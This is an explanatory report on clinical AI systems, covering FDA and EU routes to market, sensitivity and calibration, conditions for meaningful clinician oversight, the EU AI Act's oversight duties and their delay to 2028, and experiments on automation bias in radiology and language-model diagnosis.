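# Human oversight of clinical AI systems and developers' accountability for changes after deployment

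## What are clinical AI systems, and who develops, uses and regulates them?

A clinical AI system is software that uses machine learning to inform or carry out a medical decision about a patient. Its behaviour comes from patterns in past data, such as old scans or hospital records, rather than rules written by a programmer. Some systems mark suspicious areas on X-rays, some estimate the risk that a patient will deteriorate, and the newest ones write text. Many are legally medical devices, and most of those need clearance or certification before sale. Others do similar work but fall outside device law and don't go through this check.

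The developer, called the manufacturer in device law and the provider in the European Union's AI Act, builds the system and places it on the market. A hospital usually buys the system, connects it to its own scanners and patient records, and decides who will see the output and when. In this role, the hospital is called the deployer in the AI Act. A doctor or nurse then reads the output and decides whether to act on it. The main US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), deals mostly with the developer and has much less to do with how a hospital uses the product.

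### Three example systems

Some clinical AI systems mark the places on a mammogram or chest scan where a tumour may be. Specialist companies build most of these tools, hospitals and imaging centres buy them, and a radiologist looks at the marks alongside the image and writes the report. The FDA sorts the software by task: detection software (CADe) marks a location, diagnosis software (CADx) scores a finding that the radiologist has already picked out, and triage software (CADt) moves worrying scans up the reading queue.

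Tools of this kind do go through FDA review. Harrison.ai, a radiology software company, petitioned the agency to exempt four types under certain conditions, arguing in part that radiologists would readily notice a change that affected safety. The FDA refused in April 2026. As Carey reported in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency answered that a physician reading a screening mammogram cannot definitively tell a true alarm from a false one without sending the patient for a biopsy. The FDA's log of device news, *CDRH New* (2026), lists another notice on the exemption under 16 September.

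Some clinical AI systems use hospital records to predict sepsis, the body's overwhelming reaction to an infection, for which early treatment is very important. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, trained the best-known model for its hospital customers. Doctors and nurses act on the alerts. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that more than half of US hospitals use the model, while TechTarget puts Epic's share of the acute care market at 42% for 2024. These figures seem inconsistent unless the two sources count hospitals differently. MedCity News (2026) reported that many sepsis tools have run without FDA review, as general decision support software.

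One competitor, Bayesian Health, did seek review of its sepsis warning system, which researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed. The FDA cleared it on 30 April 2026. The software reads 115 items from the patient's record and displays a flag, "Sepsis Risk High". The FDA's clearance file (2026) warns clinicians against relying on the flag alone. Seven months before the clearance, Cleveland Clinic (2025) announced that Bayesian's sepsis software was already running in thirteen of its hospitals.

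A **language-model assistant that drafts notes or advice** might turn a recorded consultation into a clinic note, draft a reply to a patient's message, or suggest what to do next. Often one company makes a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) and another builds the medical product on top of it. A hospital or clinic buys the product, and a clinician is supposed to read the draft, correct it and sign it.

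No regulator in the United States has reviewed these assistants. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, found no authorised device that used generative AI, the kind that produces new text or images, as of September 2026. Two products have received the FDA's "breakthrough" designation, which gives companies closer contact with the agency during development but not permission to sell. A patient-facing application from RecovryAI received it in March 2026, and *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced it in November for software that drafts radiology reports. In August 2026, the FDA was still asking for comments, in a discussion paper, on how to assess generative AI devices.

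A product that uses a foundation model can still reach the market. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes a detection tool that uses one and went through the FDA's ordinary clearance route. The tool outputs a location on an image.

### Routes to market

US law sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high), and the class largely determines the route. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) sets out three routes that matter for AI:

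- **510(k) clearance** is the usual one for moderate-risk products. The developer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate, in intended use, technology and performance testing.
- **De Novo classification** is for a low- or moderate-risk device that has no predicate. Once the FDA grants it, the device can serve as the predicate for others.
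- **Premarket approval (PMA)** is for high-risk devices and requires clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness.

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices held 1,614 entries after the agency updated it on 4 September 2026. *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Authorization Pathways* (Laurent, 2026) takes this figure from the agency's download the next day. In Mesko's breakdown, 1,553 entries came through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval, and 1,230 belong to radiology. The FDA cautions that the list is not comprehensive. The agency finds entries mainly by searching published summaries for AI-related terms, so a device whose summary omits those terms may not appear.

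Because 96% of the devices took one route, how broadly the FDA interprets "substantially equivalent" matters. Bayesian's predicate was the Sepsis ImmunoScore, which had been authorized through De Novo. The ImmunoScore makes a single prediction from up to 22 inputs, for a patient whose doctor already suspects sepsis and has ordered a blood culture. Bayesian's software continuously monitors every adult patient, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis. The FDA judged the two equivalent because both help clinicians assess the same risk from the same kind of record.

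The FDA does scrutinize 510(k) applications. When it answered the Harrison.ai petition, it said that over several years it had put every application under one radiology product code on hold, in each case partly because of weak performance testing or results. But the testing it accepts is often modest. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that manufacturers reported a formal clinical trial for 8.6% of the devices it examined and a retrospective analysis of existing patient data for 68.6%. For the remaining 22.8%, they reported no clinical testing and relied on the device's similarity to the predicate.

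The European Union has no central agency equivalent to the FDA. A developer puts a CE mark on its product to declare that it meets the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. The developer can do this alone for the lowest-risk devices, but for all others a notified body (an independent organisation, often a private company, designated by a national government) must first examine the developer's quality system and technical documents. The regulation places most software that informs diagnosis or treatment above the lowest class, so most clinical AI needs this examination. The developer must also supply a clinical evaluation, which need not include a new trial. France applies these rules as a member state, and Great Britain accepts the CE mark alongside its own mark.

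Some clinical software falls outside device law. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded several kinds, including software for administrative support and software that serves as the patient record. It also excluded software that gives a health professional recommendations, provided the professional can independently review the basis for them and the software meets certain other conditions. A note-drafting assistant could plausibly qualify for one of these exclusions, while an assistant that proposes a diagnosis is much closer to being regulated as a device. The decision support exclusion depends on human oversight, because Congress assumed that a clinician would be able to check the reasoning. European law has no matching exemption, and a sepsis score that informs the treatment of individual patients would normally need a CE mark.

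### How to measure performance

Four measures come up again and again in arguments about these systems, and the Epic sepsis score is a good case for learning them. A 2021 study tested it on hospital patients. The model missed 67% of those with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all patients, as Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) recount in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. When it did alert, the chance that the patient had sepsis was 12%, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Those three figures are enough to reconstruct roughly what happens to 1,000 patients:

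| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 158 | 180 |
| No alert | 44 | 776 | 820 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

**Sensitivity** is the share of people with the condition whom the system flags (22 of 66, or 33%). **Specificity** is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag (776 of 934, or 83%). **Positive predictive value** is the share of alerts that are correct (22 of 180, or 12%). This last measure affects clinicians most directly, because they have to check about eight flagged patients to find one case. A hospital can lower the alert threshold to catch more of the 44 missed patients, but this will raise the number of false alarms above 158.

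Positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is. If the same model, with the same sensitivity and specificity, is used on a ward where only 20 patients in 1,000 develop sepsis, its positive predictive value falls to about 4%. The other measures also vary between hospitals, so results from one hospital are weak evidence of how a model will perform at another. University of Michigan researchers and colleagues found that Epic's model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis cases, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses at once.

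**Calibration** is how closely a model's predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. If a well-calibrated model assigns a 20% risk to each of 100 patients, about 20 of them should develop the condition. A model can rank patients correctly and still be poorly calibrated. If every estimate is double the true risk, the ranking stays the same, but a hospital that treats everyone with an estimate above 20% is treating everyone whose true risk is above 10%. Zahran, Fuqha and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, point to a stroke model that ranks patients very well. Given one patient with the outcome and one without, it assigns the higher risk to the patient with the outcome about nine times in ten. They argue that its calibration still needs checking before it guides treatment.

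### Locked, updated and learning software

Medical AI software differs in whether and how it changes after installation. Locked software returns the same output for the same input for as long as it stays installed. Other software changes in steps: the developer retrains or adjusts the model, tests it and releases a new version, which stays fixed until the next one. Software that learns in use adjusts itself from new cases as it runs, so there is no release to inspect before each change. Popular accounts often describe medical AI as constantly learning, which is true only of this last kind. Mesko, for instance, writes of the difficulty of regulating an algorithm that never stops changing.

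Some developers update their clinical AI systems step by step. In June 2022, Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*) that it had released an updated sepsis model the previous autumn. *Performance evaluation methods for improvements at post-market* examined 69 AI imaging devices that the FDA had authorised by June 2022 and found eight products whose developers had submitted improved versions to the agency. Systems that keep learning in use fit the US regulatory system badly. The Congressional Research Service notes that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time, expects it to stay largely the same afterwards, and requires a new submission for significant changes unless it has authorised a plan for them in advance. Bayesian's sepsis tool has no such plan, according to the FDA's database entry (2026). Even locked software can perform worse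 over time, because the patients and the equipment around it change.

### What authorisation leaves unknown

An authorisation permits a developer to sell a product for a stated use, but it does not show that patients do better when a hospital adopts the product. For most devices, no published study shows whether they do.

Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for clinical trials of all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They searched the medical literature for the device names together with terms such as mortality and readmission, took trial registration numbers from the FDA's online summaries, and looked for publications from those trials. They found registered trials for only 34 devices (2.5%). Twelve had posted results and twelve had a peer-reviewed publication. Three had a trial whose main endpoint was something a patient would notice, such as death, serious illness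 or the ability to function. Most of the other trials measured diagnostic accuracy. In radiology, three of 1,059 devices had a registered trial. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials, and 25 enrolled 500 people or fewer.

The count of three should be read as a minimum, because it includes a trial only if an FDA summary linked to its registration. This method would miss a trial that began after clearance, or one that the summary left out. The reviewers describe searching 510(k) summaries, so they may have missed some devices on the premarket approval route, where clinical evidence is compulsory. They could not open every summary, and they did not look systematically for unregistered studies. The label "prospective" does not fit all 34, since their table classes four as retrospective. The review had no comparison group of devices without AI, so it can't show that AI is worse in this respect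 than other medical technology.

I doubt that better searching would overturn the picture, though.

Counts using other methods give similar results. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covered 691 devices authorised up to 2023 and found six randomised trials. Fewer than half of the devices had a reported sample size.

Some products don't need a trial with deaths as the endpoint. For software that measures an angle on a bone scan, accuracy may be enough. An alert, however, helps only if someone acts on it in time and the action works. Zahran and colleagues describe a randomised trial at four stroke centres in which clot removal started 11 minutes sooner with automated detection of blocked arteries and a messaging system for the team. The trial did not establish that patients recovered better. In a study of software that flags bleeding in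 the brain, radiologists did not report the scans any faster.

CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* describes a study of Bayesian's sepsis tool that covered more than 764,000 patient encounters at five hospitals. Sepsis patients were 18% less likely to die in hospital when clinicians acted on the tool's alerts. Some of that difference could have other causes, because clinicians who respond promptly to an alert may differ from those who don't, and so may their patients.

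Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that the FDA receives reports from manufacturers and has monitoring channels that the public cannot see, so missing publications don't prove that a system is unmonitored. A hospital deciding whether to buy a system has no access to those reports or channels. Trials also take time, and developers release new versions quickly, so the version tested may no longer be in use when the results are published.

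## What makes human oversight of medical AI meaningful?

Human oversight consists of the arrangements that let people understand, check, override and stop an AI system. In medicine, this usually means that a clinician reads the output and decides whether to act on it, which is called having a "human in the loop". The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend this (Toro-Tobon, 2026, *Clinician in the loop*). But a clinician's presence protects the patient only if the clinician can tell a bad output from a good one and do something about it.

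Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen that names four conditions for meaningful oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them, and a practical ability to intervene. *Humans in the Loop*, by the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), gives a similar list of conditions under which a person can fairly answer for a decision made with an algorithm. For a hospital, it helps to use five conditions, which separate knowledge of the system from evidence about the patient and cover what happens when the system is off.

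### The five conditions

The overseer has to understand where the system fails. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes an algorithm that detected pneumonia on X-rays. It worked well at the hospital where researchers developed it but failed elsewhere, because it had learned features of that hospital's physical surroundings. A doctor at another hospital, looking at one X-ray and one result, had no way to notice this. Clinicians depend on developers to tell them about such limits, and developers often haven't. Fewer than 5% of the AI systems that the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020 came with information on the racial make-up of their data.

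Even a clinician who knows the system well needs evidence, such as the biopsy in the FDA's mammogram example, to judge a particular output. Developers sometimes offer an explanation from the software instead, such as a highlighted region or a list of the factors behind a score. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed studies of such explanations and found that they did not help people use predictions better. In some studies, the explanations made people trust wrong predictions more. So the evidence should come from outside the system, for instance an examination or a second test.

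Checking an AI tool's output takes time, and disagreeing with it usually takes longer than agreeing. Toro-Tobon describes an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the flag, the patient may receive unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy, and she may be liable if the tool turns out to be right. When she is busy, the extra work and the risk of liability push her towards accepting the flag.

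Clinicians almost everywhere have formal authority to override AI systems, but using it can be risky for them. Crootof and colleagues give the example of NarxCare, a score that many American doctors have to consult before prescribing opioids. The company behind it insists that the score does not replace a doctor's judgement, though a doctor who prescribes against a high score risks prosecution for overprescribing. A junior doctor can usually ignore a single output, but switching the system off requires someone with authority over the whole department.

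The last condition is that staff can treat patients safely without the system. Crootof and colleagues describe the navigation system of the American warship USS John McCain, which had so many glitches that the captain often ran it in a backup manual mode. That mode disabled built-in safeguards, which made the ship's later accident possible. Turning off a hospital's sepsis alerts could likewise leave patients worse off if the hospital had dropped its old sepsis checks when it introduced the alerts, or if its staff had lost practice at spotting sepsis themselves.

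### When review reduces errors

A little algebra shows how good a reviewer has to be. Suppose the model is wrong in a share *e* of cases. The reviewer catches and corrects a share *d* of those errors, and wrongly overrides a share *f* of the outputs that were correct. Two kinds of error remain: the model's errors that the reviewer missed, *e*(1 − *d*), and the new ones that the reviewer introduced, (1 − *e*)*f*. The final error rate is therefore

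*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose a model is wrong 5% of the time, and a reviewer catches 60% of its errors but wrongly overrides 3% of its correct outputs. In 1,000 cases, the model makes 50 errors, of which the reviewer fixes 30 and misses 20. The reviewer also introduces an average of 28.5 errors by overriding some of the 950 correct outputs. That leaves 48.5 errors, an error rate of 4.85%, so reviewing all 1,000 cases removes a net 1.5 errors.

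Review lowers the error rate only when *ed* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*, which is the same as saying that *d*/*f* must exceed (1 − *e*)/*e*. With a 5% error rate, the reviewer has to be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. The reviewer in the example is 20 times as likely, so review barely helps. Better models raise the bar:

| Model's error rate | *d*/*f* must exceed | Final error rate if *d* = 60% and *f* = 3% |
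|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 10.4% |
| 5% | 19 | 4.85% |
| 1% | 99 | 3.37% |

The same reviewer nearly halves the errors of a poor model and more than triples those of a very good one. In practice *d* and *f* would probably change, since people may check less carefully and override less often when errors are rare. The calculation also assumes that a reviewer who rejects a wrong output always reaches the right answer. If they don't, review leaves more errors than the table shows.

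The formula counts all errors equally, although some matter more to patients than others. In the thyroid example, wrongly accepting the flag leads to an unnecessary biopsy, while wrongly overriding it delays cancer treatment. Review might reduce the number of errors there and still leave patients worse off. It could also increase the number and leave patients better off, if the errors the reviewer catches are the dangerous ones.

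Error rates also differ between the outputs of a single system. In the Epic sepsis example, 88% of the alerts were false, so almost any review of them is better than following them all. But the model also raised no alert for two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. A rule that a clinician must check every alert does not protect these patients, because there is no alert to check.

The five conditions matter because they affect *d* and *f*. Good evidence about the patient should raise *d* without raising *f*, while a general warning to be suspicious of the software is likely to raise both. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) similarly argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that measures against automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong) can lead people to discount good outputs too.

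*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) reports that AI systems alone can already outperform people who have access to the same systems on complex medical reasoning tasks. This means the people in those studies lost more by departing from the AI's correct answers than they gained by catching its wrong ones. The article adds that such tests don't reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice.

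### Oversight of outputs, systems and institutions

Reviewing outputs one at a time cannot lower *e*, the model's own error rate. Lowering it requires someone to look at the system as a whole.

*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* distinguishes two ways for people to oversee a deployed system. With a human in the loop, a staff member reviews an output and decides whether and how to use it. With a human *on* the loop, the software acts first, and staff review selected actions afterwards or take over cases that meet set criteria, such as high uncertainty. Many systems combine the two. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* examines a tool that rules out prostate cancer on some MRI scans by itself and sends uncertain scans for manual review. Users must also be able to send a case to a radiologist, for example when the image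 is poor, and should record why.

People who supervise a running system can find problems that nobody would see in a single case. A doctor learns very little from one false alarm, but a department head who sees forty in a week from the same scanner knows that something is wrong. Crootof and colleagues suggest building software that handles three kinds of feedback differently: a doctor's note about one error, a department head's report of a pattern, and a hospital's decision about who may use the tool and when.

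The institution makes that last decision. A hospital can refuse to buy a system, limit it to certain wards, change the alert threshold or withdraw it. It can also run the system silently first, logging the outputs without showing them to clinicians and comparing them with patients' outcomes. This gives the hospital its own estimate of *e* before anyone relies on the system.

Institutional control also has limits. It works over weeks or months, so it won't protect a patient from a wrong output the same day. It also takes expertise and staff, which many smaller hospitals lack. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (Price, 2026) describes three levels of governance, made up of central bodies such as the FDA, hospitals, and the clinicians treating patients. According to The Regulatory Review's summary of Price's argument, small hospitals that can't do their share of governance end up passing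 it to their clinicians.

### Articles 14 and 26(2) of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides these tasks between the developer and the hospital. Its heavier duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include most AI medical devices. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a device is high-risk if it is an AI system or has one as a safety component, and if device law requires an outside body to assess it.

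Article 14, as currently worded on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The developer can build oversight measures into the product, specify measures for the hospital to carry out, or do both. Paragraph 4 lists five things that overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

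Article 26(2) requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (quoted in Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026, *The EU AI Act*). The Act mostly states the results required and leaves the means open, so the last two columns below are a practical reading of the two articles together.

| Article 14(4) | What the overseer must be able to do | What this asks of the developer | What this asks of the hospital |
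|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it and notice anomalies | Disclose known weaknesses and the patients in the test data; provide a way to follow performance | Train the overseers and give someone the job of watching for problems |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Design the screen and the instructions to discourage blind acceptance | Set workloads that leave room to disagree |
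| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Explain what a score or mark means and supply tools for reading it | Check that staff read it as intended |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output | Make overriding possible in every case | Let staff override without a penalty |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely | Provide a stop control or similar procedure | Decide who may use it, and plan for care without the system |

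Of the five conditions, the law covers understanding and authority well and the other three less well. Article 14 doesn't mention time, although "necessary support" in Article 26(2) could reasonably include it. Point (e) requires the software to halt in a safe state but doesn't address whether the ward can then carry on safely. Neither provision requires anyone to measure whether the overseers catch errors.

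Point (b) has attracted the most criticism. Laux and Ruschemeier believe it is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. Point (b) puts the duty on the developer, who controls the design of the screen and the instructions. But research on automation bias also links it to fatigue, workload, training and whether people have to answer for the outcome, which the hospital mostly controls. A developer might try to comply by adding a warning to the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that regulators should instead read the article as requiring measures that make the bias less likely, and that technical standards should draw on current research. Enforcement will be difficult either way, because one wrong decision doesn't prove bias, and in many cases no one can say for certain what the unbiased decision would have been.

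Hospitals do not seem ready to meet their obligations under the EU AI Act. Dennstädt and colleagues cite an EU study in which only 26% of the hospital representatives surveyed felt prepared for them. Fines for breaking the Act's rules on high-risk systems can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

### The Digital Omnibus and the delay to 2028

None of these duties binds medical devices yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 August 2028. According to its preamble, the date moved because the technical standards and the national bodies that would assess products were late. The regulation also weakened the Act's general duty on AI literacy. Developers and hospitals no longer have to ensure that staff know enough about AI, only to take measures that support their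 learning.

Whether medical devices should stay under the Act's high-risk duties at all was more closely contested. The Act lists EU product laws in two groups. Its high-risk duties apply directly to products covered by Section A, which include medical devices. For products covered by Section B, the requirements mostly have to be introduced through the law for that sector. In March 2026 the European Parliament voted to move every law in Section A to Section B, including the two on medical devices and diagnostic tests. IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* gives the case for the change, which is that manufacturers would have one main assessment under device law and face less overlap, paperwork and legal uncertainty.

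MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, supported Parliament. In *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, its director of digital health, Olbrechts (2026), argued that the safeguards would stay and only the place of assessment would change. Device law already requires a company that makes AI software for finding cancer in tissue samples to show that the product is clinically valid and to monitor it after sale. He thought a separate procedure for the AI part would repeat that work "without adding a single meaningful patient safety check". He also argued that assessors can judge the risk of an AI component properly only as part of the whole device.

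Three legal scholars made the opposite case in Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026). They warned that safeguards would depend on later legislation and standards with no guaranteed date, and noted that device law mainly covers manufacturers and puts no comparable duties on hospitals that use AI. Olbrechts accepted the first concern and called for quick action, but his article doesn't address the second, which is a serious omission for human oversight. Duplication is a much less convincing complaint about oversight than about risk management or technical files. Device law already requires much the same for those, but the analysis of the prostate tool found no specific human oversight requirement in the Medical Device Regulation.

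The Council, which represents the member states, wanted to keep both sets of rules and prevailed. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) reported the agreement of 7 May with regret. On 16 June the European Parliament (2026) replaced its March amendments with the agreed text. Only machinery moved to Section B, but as a concession, the Commission may limit particular AI Act duties where a sector's own law gives equivalent protection.

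The duties may still apply to fewer systems than this suggests. A product already on the market before 2 August 2028 comes under them only if its design changes significantly after that date. High-risk systems intended for use by public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. The number of older systems covered may therefore depend a lot on whether public hospitals count as public authorities. The outcome of the May agreement could also change. Taylor Wessing notes that a Commission proposal of December 2025, still under negotiation when the firm wrote, would make device law the main framework and apply the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent.

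### Do oversight rules protect patients or excuse weak systems?

Some critics think such rules can make matters worse. Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that most evidence shows people can't provide the oversight these policies require. He also argues that the policies do harm by making it acceptable to use algorithms that officials would not trust alone. His main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score at sentencing. The court worried about errors and bias in the score but relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. Green argues that if the score was too unreliable to use without a judge, the court had little evidence that adding one would fix the problem.

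Policymakers assume that a person and a machine together will have the strengths of both. Crootof and colleagues call this mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". In practice, the combination has weaknesses of its own, such as clumsy handovers and misplaced trust.

The other charge is that human oversight shifts blame onto people who had no real control. Crootof and colleagues borrow the term "liability sponge" for such a person. Green gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man on the basis of a facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigation and the companies behind the technology blamed its users, although the chief and the companies had chosen to introduce a system that, by the chief's own account, was wrong 96% of the time. Toro-Tobon sees the same shift in medicine, from developers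 to doctors. Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argue in a *Lancet* viewpoint, summarised by Pakenham-Walsh (2026) in *Who's really in the loop?*, that clinician review is more a symbolic reassurance than a real protection. They want liability to move towards the organisations that design and deploy the tools, which is a separate matter from how courts actually divide it.

One reply to this is that the law has improved. Crootof and colleagues used the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example of what to avoid, partly because it gave the user of a system no oversight duty beyond following the developer's instructions. Article 26(2) now requires hospitals to appoint trained people with authority and support. That answers part of the criticism, but not their complaint that nobody is responsible for how the person and the machine perform together.

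Evidence from courts and police stations may not fully carry over to hospitals. A radiologist can often compare a reading with the biopsy result and improve, whereas a judge who detains someone never learns what that person would have done if released. Results also vary within government. Green mentions a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. These differences are a good reason to test oversight in each setting.

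Clinicians also explain decisions, take account of what the patient wants, and answer for the result, none of which an error rate captures. Crootof and colleagues count these among the legitimate reasons to involve a person, but they insist that regulators specify which job the person is there to do. Someone whose job is to catch errors needs the evidence and time to do so, while rechecking every output may be unnecessary if the job is to explain a decision to a patient.

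The critics disagree on a remedy. Few would remove the clinician, though the investor Vinod Khosla and the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel come close. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports their argument that keeping people in the loop may worsen care. It also cites a survey in which 99% of physicians said they should keep the final say. Physicians have an interest in that answer, but it could still be right. Price takes a middle position. For now, he would give clinicians narrow, clearly defined oversight tasks, with training and support. In the long run, he wants developers to test systems with minimal clinician oversight, and experts to audit random samples once the systems are in use.

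Green would require a public agency to justify an algorithm in writing, show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and win approval after public review before adopting it. A hospital held to this standard would have to measure *d* and *f* with its own clinicians, or at least find a study of similar ones, before counting their review as a safeguard. A large teaching hospital could probably do this for a few important systems, but a small one would need the developer or a regulator to do it.

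## How well do clinicians catch the errors of AI systems?

In laboratory experiments, clinicians who see a wrong AI output usually do worse than they would have without AI. In the largest trial in routine care, however, radiologists who worked with AI found more cancers than those without it. These results are compatible because the experiments mainly measured what happens when the system is wrong, while the trial measured the overall effect across all patients.

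### Errors in reading images

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms. Each came with a rating on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks, and the radiologists believed that a new AI system had produced the ratings. The first 10 ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

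*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* describes a similar test of false alarms. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI, and on some of the scans the software had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. In both experiments the effect depended on the reader's experience:

| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly, AI right | Mammograms rated correctly, AI wrong | Scans with a false AI mark rated normal, without AI | The same scans rated normal, with AI |
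|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The false marks had no effect on the most experienced readers of brain scans, although each of those percentages comes from only 30 readings. In the mammogram experiment, even very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the wrongly labelled images. Someone who accepted all 40 suggestions would have been right 70% of the time. Going by the group averages, the least experienced readers were right about 62% of the time and the most experienced about 71%, so of these two groups only the most experienced did better than the software, by about one percentage point.

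These figures probably overstate the problem in practice. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that the AI system was simulated, it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists, but not how often they do so in a working clinic.

A 2026 study from the University of Nottingham tested readers with a commercial AI product. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers assessed 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it, while cameras tracked their eyes. On cancers that the software had failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They also looked at these images slightly less when using AI. On normal images that the software had wrongly marked,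 specificity rose from 21% to 39% with AI. In one such case, six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without AI, but only two did with it. Perhaps the low suspicion scores next to the software's marks reassured them.

This was a small pilot, and the researchers deliberately filled the test set with software errors. Still, it suggests that a missing mark is more dangerous than a false one, because a radiologist can look at a false mark and dismiss it.

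### Errors in written advice

Language models give clinicians a diagnosis in prose rather than a mark on an image. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians difficult written cases, with or without access to GPT-4, now an old model. Sánchez reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians mostly failed to benefit from the good advice available to them, possibly because they asked poor questions or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial didn't test either explanation.

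In a later trial in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-4o that they could consult or ignore. All of them had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with unaltered advice, and the gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Because only half of this group's recommendations contained errors, the loss on those cases was presumably about twice as large. It was probably larger still for physicians who read the advice, since only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

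People also follow bad advice from other people. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert.

### Do explanations help clinicians spot errors?

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations of a model's predictions help clinicians notice bad reasoning, and found no significant benefit. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing a patient's breathing failure. Without AI, the participants were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and predictions from a deliberately biased model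 lowered it by 11.3 points. Adding explanations to the biased model's predictions reduced the drop to 9.1 points, which was not a significant improvement.

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, which gave clinicians visible clues to the AI's bias.

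Language models can give explanations in words, which might work better than a highlighted region. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomised 101 American radiologists to four groups. One group had no AI, and the others saw GPT-4's answer as a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a step-by-step argument. Each radiologist assessed 20 cases. The step-by-step group was 12.2 points more accurate than the group without AI, while the other two formats did not significantly improve accuracy.

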